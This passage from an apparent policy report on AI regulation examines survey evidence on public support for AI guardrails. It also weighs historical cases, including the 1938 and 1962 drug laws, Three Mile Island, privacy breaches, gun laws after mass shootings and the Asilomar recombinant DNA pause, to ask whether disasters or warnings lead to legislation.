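A laboratory study suggests that stating probabilities could limit the damage from false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide whether to salt roads before a possible frost. More false alarms made people less willing to follow the advice, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of frost improved their decisions. AI experts could also state probabilities, although they have much less data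 than weather forecasters and disagree far more.

### Support before any disaster

Warnings about AI can change what people believe even without an incident. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, with short introductions. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

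Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. In both experiments that used a five-point scale, headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point.

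The experiments mainly tested a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. The results did not consistently support it. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

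Campaigners can apparently warn of catastrophe without making voters care less about chatbots or bias, which helps a coalition that includes people with both kinds of worry. But politicians and funders have limited time and money, even if voters' concern is not limited in the same way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings leave open how such warnings affect institutions' agendas and funding.

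Hoes and Gilardi studied beliefs about risk, while Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied what kind of rules people want. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This let the researchers measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

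People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference for safety was particularly strong in the United States, where people also preferred government rules to rules written by companies. Across the seven countries, neither left-right ideology nor trust in government predicted whether people thought AI needed regulation. This is limited evidence about American parties because it pools the United States with six other countries and measures ideology rather than party.

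There are good reasons to doubt that these survey answers will last. Hoes and Gilardi asked their questions soon after people read the headlines, and the effect may have worn off within days. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people could choose safety without losing a job or a favorite product. The survey also measured opinion only once, and Lundgren and Tallberg expect opinion to change as people encounter AI's effects. They compare AI with nuclear energy, where major events have changed public opinion.

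In Annenberg's two 2026 surveys, support for regulation held up from spring to summer without a serious harm in between. This is somewhat reassuring, but the surveys were only a few months apart.

### Substitutes for an incident

Expert testimony can change minds, at least briefly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed it with him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

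Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the effect because people chose from broad ranges and the median moved up by only one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Estimates changed most among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

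The audience was far from typical, since 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Soares, the speaker, co-authored the study. Still, the results suggest that testimony works best on people who have not thought much about AI, and most voters are probably in that group. It is hard to get them to listen for an hour, but warnings from inside the industry, such as those by AI company staff in September 2026, are more likely to make the news.

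Daily use of AI reaches many more people, but it could either raise or lower their support for guardrails. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who expected AI to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety, and that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation. Someone who loses work to AI, or sees a child grow attached to a chatbot, can easily recall that example. But most uses of AI are harmless, and people can easily recall those too. Under the availability heuristic, a person who has had hundreds of useful conversations with a chatbot may find it hard to believe that a later model could be dangerous. Daily use is therefore more likely to build support for rules on jobs and children than for rules on frontier models.

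Demonstrations may do more for frontier rules, because they can show a dangerous ability before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic's announcement about its Mythos model worked somewhat like a demonstration because it gave officials a specific example of what AI could do, although nobody has shown that it changed any votes on the Illinois law. Skeptics can dismiss a company's claims about its own product as marketing, but tests by a government agency or an outside laboratory would be harder to dismiss. Such tests might be enough to win over the legislators and governors who decide on frontier laws, even if most voters never heard about them.

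## Do disasters produce regulation?

Disasters sometimes lead to regulation, but rarely on their own. Congress had been arguing over a drug law for four years when an untested medicine killed about a hundred Americans in 1937, and the deaths helped get the law passed. A reactor accident in 1979 killed no one but led to changes in the oversight of nuclear power. But Congress passed no general privacy law after two large data scandals, and Republican state legislatures tended to loosen gun laws after mass shootings.

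### How an event can lead to a law

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He calls such sudden calamities focusing events because they draw public and official attention to a problem. In lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, he lists three conditions: the event does or could do harm, it affects a particular community, and the public learns of it at almost the same time as officials and other insiders. A near miss can therefore qualify, but a slow loss of jobs cannot because it isn't sudden.

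Insiders who learn of a danger before the public does can deal with it quietly or prepare a defense. If everyone learns of it at once, people who already wanted change have a fresh example, and those who benefit from the current rules have to explain what went wrong. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* calls this a "window of opportunity" for new policy, but adds that events have different effects in different fields.

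The idea of a policy window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* explained why Congress takes up some subjects and ignores others. Kingdon thought a window opens only when officials see a condition as a problem, specialists have a workable proposal, and the politics are favorable. The politics depend on elections, the public mood and pressure from organized groups. These three conditions develop largely independently, so a proposal may exist for years before anyone in power wants it. Its advocates wait for a problem they can attach it to, and they miss the window if they act too slowly.

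Under Kingdon's model, a disaster supplies the problem and may improve the politics, but it should change little if nobody has a proposal ready or if a party strong enough to block the proposal still dislikes it. The model is easy to defend in hindsight, because whenever a disaster leads to no law, someone can say the political will was missing. A fair test has to identify the proposal and its opponents before the disaster.

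In a later paper, Birkland argues that Kingdon defined focusing events too broadly. He also criticizes his own early work as "rather mechanistic" for suggesting that disasters teach officials about the underlying problem. Legislators may instead pass whatever bill is at hand.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

A 1906 law let the US government act against mislabeled or adulterated medicines but did not require companies to test a medicine before selling it. In June 1933, Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced a bill to replace that law. The Food and Drug Administration wanted changes including quality standards for food, a ban on false medical claims, and control over advertising, according to its *Part II*.

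*The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by David Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the bill, describes the next five years. Drug companies, fruit growers and newspapers opposed the bill, the newspapers apparently because they feared losing advertising. The *New York Times* put it on the front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The Senate passed a version in 1935, and the House passed its own in 1936 by 151 to 27. A day later, the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise that would have let the FDA police health advertising, and the bill died. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, but the House did not act on it that year.

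In the fall of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug for infections. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison. Its staff had checked the product's appearance, flavor and fragrance, but not its safety. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that it killed 71 adults and 34 children, though other counts differ slightly.

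FDA inspectors recovered almost all of the 240 gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that was killing people. Their only legal basis for seizing it was a false label. The company had called the product an elixir, which has to contain alcohol, and it contained none.

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. The Senate agreed to the final text without debate. The House had rejected a motion to send the bill back to committee, 59 to 27.

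Historians disagree about how much the deaths contributed to the law's passage. Each chamber had already passed a version before the disaster, so Lehnhard (1973) oversimplifies when he writes in *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* that Congress took no action toward a new law until then. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, is closer to Cavers's account, saying that negotiators had settled most of the arguments by 1937 and that the deaths hastened the final step. Cavers thought there was seldom any doubt that some law would pass. The industries did not expect to stop it and tried to weaken it instead.

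The deaths did change what the law required. Copeland's earlier bills would have made it easier to seize a dangerous medicine, but only after it was on sale, so Cavers thought the disaster could have happened even if Congress had passed one of them. After the deaths, Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced short bills that required a safety check before a new drug went on sale. The House committee added Chapman's version to the stalled bill. Companies had to send the FDA their safety tests for a new drug, and could sell it if the agency did not object in time.

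This process differs slightly from the one Kingdon described. The pending bill gave lawmakers a place to add a remedy for the disaster, though it didn't originally contain one. Supporters of AI guardrails could benefit in the same way from a bill that is already close to passing, even if it wasn't written for the kind of disaster that occurs.

Industry still won fights unrelated to the deaths. Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which had lobbied for it and did not want strong penalties. Apple growers, worried about limits on pesticide residue, persuaded the House to let any of more than 80 federal district courts block a regulation. The Agriculture Department considered the old law better than the bill with that clause, but the House passed the bill anyway. Negotiators from the two chambers later softened the clause.

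The 1938 act also received very little public attention. Cavers suspected that only a small fraction of the public knew it had passed, and five months later consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. The deaths therefore seem to have influenced mainly lawmakers and officials, which is somewhat encouraging for a coalition working on an issue that voters pay little attention to.

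### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began hearings on drug prices in 1959. He thought drug companies charged too much and advertised misleadingly. According to MDedge, the resulting draft bill would have denied patents on modified drugs unless they worked significantly better than the originals, and let competitors license a patented drug after three years. The industry fought the bill, and it seemed doomed.

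Meanwhile, doctors abroad were discovering that thalidomide, a sedative many women took for morning sickness, caused severe deformities in babies. Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States, Part II* (2024) recounts that thousands of babies across Europe were born with them. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept the drug off the American market. She could do this because Congress had added a safety check after the Elixir deaths.

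The American manufacturer, Richardson-Merrell, had nevertheless given doctors more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets for trials, and about 20,000 patients took them. Lehnhard cites an FDA survey that identified nine malformed babies; another count was seventeen. In July 1962, Kefauver alerted the press to revive the bill. President John F. Kennedy signed the amendments on October 10, less than three months later. Both the House and the Senate had passed them without a dissenting vote. *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*, in the *New York Times*, reports the Senate vote and adds that Kefauver lost the provision meant to lower prices.

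Some parts of the new law responded directly to thalidomide. Companies had to keep records of experimental drugs, and researchers generally had to get patients' consent to trials. Other parts had little to do with it. The best known of these requires companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so proof of effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. Lehnhard notes that bills with many of the same aims were already before Congress.

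Congress passed much of Senator Estes Kefauver's drug-safety agenda but almost none of his agenda on drug prices, even though prices had prompted his hearings. The injuries caused by thalidomide gave lawmakers no reason to make medicines cheaper. An AI disaster may likewise help only the proposals that address the harm it caused. Deaths caused by a frontier model would help a testing bill but might do nothing for rules on AI in hiring, even if the same senators sponsored both.

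Thalidomide was closer to a near miss than a serious harm in the United States, because the FDA had not approved it. Most of the thousands of victims were in other countries. American lawmakers could still see how easily the same harm might have happened at home, and they could celebrate Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had refused to approve the drug. People use the same AI models all over the world, so a disaster abroad could plausibly affect American AI law too.

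### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor core melted. The accident released little radiation and killed nobody, and most later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. The cleanup lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. The accident was a borderline case of serious harm if judged by cost alone, but a near miss in its effect on people.

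In December 1978, three months before the Three Mile Island accident, a task force from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, and the Environmental Protection Agency recommended emergency plans for the area within about 10 miles of each nuclear plant, and plans to protect food and water within about 50 miles. In August 1980, 17 months after the accident, the NRC made such plans a condition of a plant's license. It also temporarily stopped issuing new operating licenses and required better training for operators and clearer control rooms.

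Most of this did not require a new law. The NRC already had the power to license reactors, so a majority of its five commissioners could change the rules without waiting for Congress. Congress did support emergency planning in a 1980 law that authorized the agency's budget. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of inquiry, which recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five but gave their chair more authority.

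An earlier incident shows how much publicity mattered. In September 1977, the same kind of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, and the staff found the problem in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn other plants, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. The public heard about the Three Mile Island accident as it happened, but not the Davis-Besse incident, and only Three Mile Island led to changes in the rules.

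No federal agency has comparable licensing power over frontier models. After an AI near miss, officials would have to stretch laws written for other purposes or ask Congress for new authority. The FRONTIER Act would narrow this gap by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. Giving an agency power before an incident may therefore matter more than having a bill ready, since the agency could act without needing 60 votes in the Senate.

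### Two privacy scandals and no general law

In September 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax revealed that hackers had stolen personal data on what turned out to be about 147 million Americans. Many of the records included Social Security numbers, which people can rarely change. The breach cost Equifax more than $1 billion, so it would have counted as a serious harm if AI had caused it. In March 2018, journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, nearly all without their consent.

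Both scandals had an obvious culprit and a great many victims. Members of both parties criticized the companies, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress for two days. Lawmakers had several privacy bills to choose from. But the only change Congress made to federal privacy law soon afterward was a small one, the right to freeze credit reports for free, which it included in a May 2018 law that mainly loosened banking rules.

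Regulators used their existing powers. In 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal agencies and states, and the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion. California passed a general privacy law in June 2018, three months after the Cambridge Analytica story, by 73 to 0 in the Assembly and 36 to 0 in the Senate. California's legislators were also under pressure from campaigners, who had collected enough signatures to put a stricter measure on the November ballot and agreed to withdraw it if a law passed first.

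Congress came closest to passing a comprehensive privacy law in July 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill never reached the House floor. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker, objected that it would weaken California's privacy protections, and Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. Republicans and businesses wanted one national standard and feared lawsuits by private citizens.

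Of the cases here, this one most resembles the politics of AI. Large majorities wanted a law, members of both parties sponsored one, and some states had already acted, but the two parties could not agree on whether it should preempt state laws. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and many proposals, but none that enough members could accept. A scandal can make lawmakers more willing to compromise, but they still have to agree on the terms. The harm was also hard to see, since people whose identities were stolen could rarely prove which breach was to blame.

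| Event | Harm | Proposal already waiting | Time to new rules | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | About 105 deaths | Copeland's bill, first introduced in 1933 | About 8 months | Senate accepted the final text without debate |
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Thousands of malformed babies abroad; 9 to 17 in US trials | Kefauver's bill, after hearings that began in 1959 | Under 3 months from Kefauver's alert to the press | No votes against in either chamber |
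| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No deaths; cleanup cost about $1 billion | Task force plan of 1978 for emergency zones | 17 months to the main rule | NRC commissioners decided |
| Equifax, 2017 | Stolen data on about 147 million people | Several bills, none with enough support | No general federal law | Committee approved a bill 53–2 in 2022; no House or Senate vote |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | Misused data on up to 87 million people | The same bills; a ballot measure in California | No general federal law; 3 months in California | California: 73–0 and 36–0 |

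### After mass shootings, the party in power decided

These cases can't show how often disasters lead to laws, because people remember them for different reasons. It is better to take every disaster of one type and see what legislators did next. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin did this for American states between 1989 and 2014 in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2019). They found 169 shootings in which someone killed at least four people, excluding those connected to gangs or other crimes and most killings within families. They also collected 20,409 gun bills from all 50 states, 3,199 of which became law.

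The researchers compared how lawmaking changed in states that had just had a mass shooting with how it changed in the other states over the same period. Shootings are rare and hard to predict, so a difference between the two groups is probably an effect of the shooting. The model is

expected number of bills = exp(*a* + *y* + *dt* + *bS* + *cX*)

where *a* is the state's usual level of activity, *y* captures national conditions that year, *dt* is the state's own trend over time, and *X* stands for other conditions such as unemployment. *S* is 1 if the state had a mass shooting the year before and 0 if it did not, so a shooting multiplies the expected number of bills by e^*b*.

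Luca and colleagues estimated that a mass shooting led to about 15% more gun bills the following year, or roughly 2.4 more in an average state, which introduced about 16 a year. Each additional death raised the number by 2.3%. Mass shootings caused only about 0.13% of gun deaths, but one death in a mass shooting seemed to have as much effect on the number of bills as about 125 ordinary gun homicides. That last estimate is rough, partly because ordinary homicides are less random.

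A single visible event can influence legislators far more than a larger number of scattered deaths. The same may be true of AI, where a hundred deaths in one accident would probably lead to many more bills than a hundred deaths spread over several years.

But bills are easy to introduce, and the results for laws are quite different. The researchers paid people who didn't know what the study was about to read summaries of the laws and judge whether each one tightened or loosened gun restrictions.

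| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | 48% more | 11% more, not statistically significant |
| Gun laws passed | 32% more | 7% more, not statistically significant |
| Laws that loosened restrictions | 115% more | Fewer, not statistically significant |
| Laws that tightened restrictions | No significant effect | No significant effect |

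After mass shootings, Republican legislatures passed more than twice as many laws loosening gun restrictions as they otherwise would have. When a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the state responded by allowing more school staff to carry guns. Some legislators argued that armed teachers could stop an attacker. Supporters and opponents of gun control drew opposite conclusions from the same deaths. Gun owners were also better organized. Groups that favored gun control had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association.

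Two readers judged each law in the study but agreed on only 52%, so the results on tightening and loosening come from 37% of the laws. The estimates for stricter laws are imprecise. The researchers did find an increase in stricter laws after shootings with at least ten deaths, but only 11 cases support it. The method cannot detect a national response, because such a response would also affect the comparison states.

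Some later events fit the result for very deadly shootings. Within a month of the Parkland shooting, Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a gun to 21 and let courts take guns from dangerous people. In Congress, a bipartisan background-check proposal won 54 of the 60 votes it needed in April 2013, after the murder of 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Congress passed a modest gun law in June 2022, a month after the school massacre in Uvalde, Texas. Christopher Poliquin, one of the study's three researchers, told UCLA Anderson Review that supporters of stricter gun laws had become better organized and better prepared with specific policies.

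Voters may also object to what their legislators do. Yousaf (2021) found in *Sticking to One's Guns* that mass shootings reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the counties where they occurred. A loss of that size is enough to decide a very close race, but too small and local to threaten most state majorities.

The parties had taken opposite sides on guns long before most of these shootings, whereas majorities of both parties still want more regulation of AI. A disaster is more likely to lead to guardrails than to a partisan fight if that agreement lasts, but it could deepen the split if the agreement breaks down first. After a cyberattack by a foreign AI system, for example, one party might demand tests for American models while the other wanted to free American companies to build better defenses.

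### Disasters that changed nothing

Most books about disasters and regulation start from cases in which something changed. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies of how governments in the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. Some governments made cosmetic changes that hid inaction, while others tightened standards, required more transparency or reorganized their agencies.

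Edward Balleisen, a historian at Duke University, had earlier suggested in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014) several factors that might separate major changes from cosmetic ones. One was how far the government had already invested in reforms that opponents had blocked. Others were a severe harm with clear victims and villains, a persuasive account of what went wrong, a series of similar crises, and a sense among the public that it could happen to them. These were ideas for the project to explore rather than measured effects. They fit the drug laws well, but the Equifax breach had most of them and did not lead to major change.

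Balleisen also warned that the whole process often takes a decade or more, because investigators must find the causes and officials must write the rules. The months between a disaster and the signing of a law can therefore make regulation look faster than it is. After the global financial crisis, for example, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, but regulators spent years turning it into detailed rules.

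Jonathan Wiener, another of the book's editors, pointed out that a crisis may affect the kind of regulation as well as the amount. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener 2014) listed possible responses, including disclosure rules, stricter standards, higher penalties, new agencies and funding for research. Asking only whether a law passed would treat a reporting duty and a ban as the same result. Wiener also suggested that an accident can cause more outrage in a safer society, because people no longer expect it.

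Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain in the book's conclusion, *Recalibrating risk*, that they chose crises that were typically followed by some regulatory change, because they wanted to know how change happens rather than how often. They name Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that may not have produced significant regulatory change, and the Acid Rain Program of 1990 as regulation that needed no crisis. They also include mass shootings among the crises that perhaps changed little, which is hard to reconcile with Luca and colleagues' results unless only stricter laws count as change.

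Choosing cases this way creates a selection problem. Suppose a country has 200 disasters, 20 of which lead to a safety law, and another 10 safety laws pass without any disaster. A historian who studies the 30 laws will find that two-thirds followed a disaster (20 ÷ 30), while one who studies the 200 disasters will find that only a tenth led to a law (20 ÷ 200). Supporters of AI guardrails need the second figure if they want to know how likely a disaster is to lead to a law.

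Even the second figure can't show that disasters help unless it is compared with how often laws pass without a disaster. Luca and colleagues made that comparison by using other states. Nobody appears to have done the same for new technologies in general. It would be difficult because there is no complete list of technological disasters, and forgotten ones are the hardest to find. Davis-Besse, for example, would be missing from most lists if Three Mile Island had not made people look back at it.

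In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin observed that researchers commonly say new regulation follows crises, tragedies or scandals. Balleisen and colleagues quote their complaint that this belief is so widespread that it "remains virtually unexamined." Carpenter and Sin's own example was the 1938 drug law, perhaps the best-known case of a law that followed a tragedy.

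### Do crises produce bad laws?

A law that follows a disaster may still be a poor one. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group that opposes much federal regulation, accuses Congress in *Dying for Regulatory Reform* of "exaggerated legislative responses to perceived health crises" and cites the laws of 1938 and 1962 as examples. The economist Sam Peltzman offered stronger evidence in 1973, arguing that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had cost patients more than they saved. Other economists replied that new drugs had become scarcer in other countries too, so the law could not explain the whole decline.

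Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made the most influential version of the argument in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, by 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate, a month after the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud. The act set rules for how companies organize their audits, for example by barring auditors from selling many other services to the same client. Romano reviewed the research on several of these rules, which lawmakers in a hurry had hardly discussed, and concluded that most of it gave no reason to expect the rules to work.

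According to Romano, advocates had been promoting many of these ideas for years and used the scandal to get them enacted. This is the process Kingdon described, though Romano dislikes the result. A proposal that is ready when a disaster happens isn't necessarily a good response to it, as the 1962 effectiveness rule also shows. Romano later proposed that crisis laws should expire unless Congress reviews and renews them.

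Robert Prentice and David Spence replied in 2007 that a fuller reading of the research supported much of Sarbanes-Oxley. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, made a more basic objection in 2012. He argued that investors can usually win only after a crash, because they are numerous and poorly organized, while financial companies are few and monitor every rule closely. He thought that waiting for a calmer moment would mean passing weak laws or none, and that an expiry date would let the industry get rid of a law once the public had stopped paying attention.

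Coffee's argument describes AI politics fairly well, since companies follow every amendment and most voters do not. But the history of the drug laws suggests that Congress does not have to choose between haste and inaction. Lawmakers had worked on most of the 1938 act for years before the Elixir deaths, and they quickly added only the safety check for new drugs. That check has lasted, and it let Kelsey keep thalidomide off the market.

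Hearings and draft bills before a disaster should therefore make a law rushed through afterward less likely to be bad. A permanent team of investigators should also help. *Policy Shock* recommends one so that governments can find out what caused a crisis before they legislate. The National Transportation Safety Board already investigates American plane crashes. For AI, the incident reports that California, New York and Illinois require could give such a team evidence to start from. Hawley and Blumenthal's seven-year testing program already has an expiry date, a provision that Romano favors but Coffee distrusts.

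## What happened to earlier warnings when no disaster came?

Congress has often waited for a disaster before finishing a safety law, but experts have also persuaded Americans to act on dangers that had not yet hurt anyone. In 1974 biologists stopped some of their own gene-splicing experiments. In 1978 the government banned most spray cans that used ozone-destroying gases, and in the late 1990s companies repaired their computers before the year 2000 could disrupt them. Congress never passed a law on gene splicing, but the ozone rules kept getting stricter. Many people decided afterward that the computer problem had been a hoax.

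### Biologists call a pause

By the early 1970s, biologists could cut DNA at chosen points and join pieces from different organisms. They usually copied the result, called recombinant DNA, by putting it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to do this with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Another scientist telephoned to object, and Berg put off the riskiest part of the experiment, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). During the dispute that followed, Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, so his accounts are well informed but not neutral.

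In June 1973, biologists at a Gordon Conference, a small research meeting, voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. The academy turned to Berg. In July 1974, Berg and a small group of colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors, to DNA that could copy itself. No law backed the request, but researchers universally observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

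About 150 scientists from 13 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide how to resume the paused research. Three days of technical argument settled little. Then a panel of lawyers described what a jury might do to a laboratory that made someone ill, and one lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson recalls that this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement. The next morning they agreed that most work could go ahead with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped launch the pause.

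The safeguards were physical containment, which meant equipment and rooms that kept organisms in, and biological containment, which meant using strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Experiments that seemed riskier needed more of both. In June 1976, NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines with four levels of laboratory, the strictest of which had airlocks and protective clothing. The guidelines were a condition of federal grants but not law, so private companies could legally ignore them.

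Asilomar alarmed many people its organizers had hoped to reassure. Time's *Doomsday* describes a wave of scare headlines afterward. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory" and called the city council into session to stop the work at Harvard. Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend experiments that required the second-strictest level of containment while a board of eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the council let the work resume, under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's.

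### Twelve bills and no law

In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a commission to study such advances, with two Republican cosponsors, according to *Germ line gene editing*. The next year Kennedy and one of the cosponsors, Jacob Javits of New York, urged President Gerald Ford to extend the NIH guidelines to all research, including work by private companies.

Twelve bills on recombinant DNA research followed in the Congress of 1977–78. Some would have licensed laboratories, and at least one would have stopped the research until someone had assessed the risks. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a history for the Congressional Research Service, records that one Senate bill and one House bill got through their full committees, but neither reached the floor.

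The bill ran into trouble partly over preemption, the federal override of local rules. Cambridge had shown that cities would write their own rules, and many scientists wanted a single national standard. Kennedy opposed giving the federal government total control. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported in June 1978 that many influential senators disagreed with him, and that aides doubted the bill could pass without some preemption. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act face almost the same problem with state AI laws.

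Scientists also lobbied hard against Kennedy's bill. In June 1977, 137 participants at a Gordon Conference signed a letter to Congress opposing it. Biologists had first raised the alarm at the same conference series four years earlier. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to regulation, reports the letter with approval. Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that legislators' enthusiasm for a law "cooled progressively during 1977-78." By January 1980 a much milder bill, which would only have required companies to tell the government about their gene-splicing work, got no action.

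### Did the coalition collapse?

NIH loosened its guidelines as Congress lost interest. A revision that took effect in January 1979 relaxed many requirements. Two more in 1980 lowered containment levels further, and in July 1981 the agency exempted experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that scientists used in about 80% of studies.

The agency had better evidence of safety than a few years without incident in a small number of laboratories, which would have been weak evidence. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, scientists examined whether K-12 could turn into an epidemic germ and concluded that this was not a serious hazard. Fredrickson admits that the molecular biologists who wrote the original guidelines had lacked advice from experts on infection, who understood better how unlikely such a change was.

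The biologist Roy Curtiss publicly changed his mind about how strict the rules should be. In 1974 he stopped some of his own experiments and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for even tighter limits than Berg's group had proposed. By April 1977 he was writing to NIH with evidence for relaxing the rules. Like every biologist in the field, he stood to gain from freer research, but he had already given up experiments he thought dangerous. That makes him more believable than someone who had opposed the rules all along.

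NIH was also regulating research that it paid for. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff called this an irreconcilable conflict of interest, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Yet when two prominent biologists proposed in 1981 to make the guidelines voluntary and end all penalties, the agency's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 to keep the guidelines compulsory for institutions that received NIH money.

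Loosening the rules for K-12 was therefore a sound response to evidence, and three decades of research did not accidentally create a new epidemic germ. The failure in Congress is harder to defend, because the harmlessness of one laboratory strain was no reason to leave companies free to ignore the rules for more dangerous organisms. The gap may have been small in practice. The National Library of Medicine says federal agencies used existing powers to make the few private laboratories comply, although Johnson, writing at the time, described most companies' compliance as voluntary.

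### Ozone: a ban based on a theory

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and, above all, spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that would destroy ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sunlight that causes skin cancer. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) cites an estimate from the period that each 1% of ozone lost would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. An executive of DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, told senators that the hypothesis was "purely speculative."

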